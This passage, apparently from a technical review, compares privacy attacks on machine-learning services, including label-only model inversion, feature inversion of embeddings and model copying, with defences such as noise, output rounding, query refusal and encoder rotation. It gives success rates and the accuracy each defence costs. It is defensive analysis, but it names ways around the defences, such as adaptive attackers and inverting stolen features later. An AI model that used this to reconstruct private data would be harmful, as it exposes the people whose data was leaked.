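Without protection, BREP-MI reconstructed 73% of its targets. In the tests of *Robust Privacy*, moderate noise lowered this to 21% with accuracy at 98.4%. The strongest noise lowered it to 4%, but accuracy had already fallen to about 82% at a slightly lower noise level. The best results used 100 copies, so each query required 100 runs of the classifier.

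The test ran a 2022 attack with its recommended settings, so it didn't include an attacker who had adapted to the noise, for example by taking larger steps. The defence could stop model copying only by making the original model less accurate, so LOKT, which begins by copying the model, might still work.

The method has little direct use against feature inversion because it protects labels. An embedding service has to return vectors that change with the text, and split inference exposes the features before the classifier produces any label.

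### After an alarm

If a detector raises an alarm, the service can refuse further queries or suspend the account. Either response stops an attack that needs more answers, but not one that has already collected enough, such as FIA-Flow after its training queries.

The service can also return less detailed outputs, such as a label without probabilities. This blocks attacks that need probabilities, but not BREP-MI, which uses only labels. An embedding service could round its vectors or add noise, but DAEI can undo part of the noise, and honest users would get poorer search results.

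A more drastic response is to rotate the encoder, replacing it with one whose features look different. PrivDFS provides evidence that this can disable an existing inverse network. In that paper, Liu and colleagues gave groups of users different secret keys, which control how the device mixes and shuffles its features. An inverse network trained for one key reached an SSIM of 0.77 on features made with that key, but only 0.19 on features made with another.

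Preparing for rotation lowers accuracy because the server's model has to work with every key. With ResNet-18 servers, accuracy was 91.1% with two keys and 85.0% with 16. A vector database's owner would have to embed every document again after each rotation. The attacker can collect new pairs and train a new inverse network, or download the new weights if they are public.

Rotating the encoder protects only future features, because the attacker can still invert stolen ones with a network trained for the old encoder. Features that resist inversion today may be inverted later. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search failed to invert NoPeek features, for example, but FIA-Flow succeeded. The owner can delete old features that nobody has stolen yet, but can't make a patient's leaked diagnosis or face private again.
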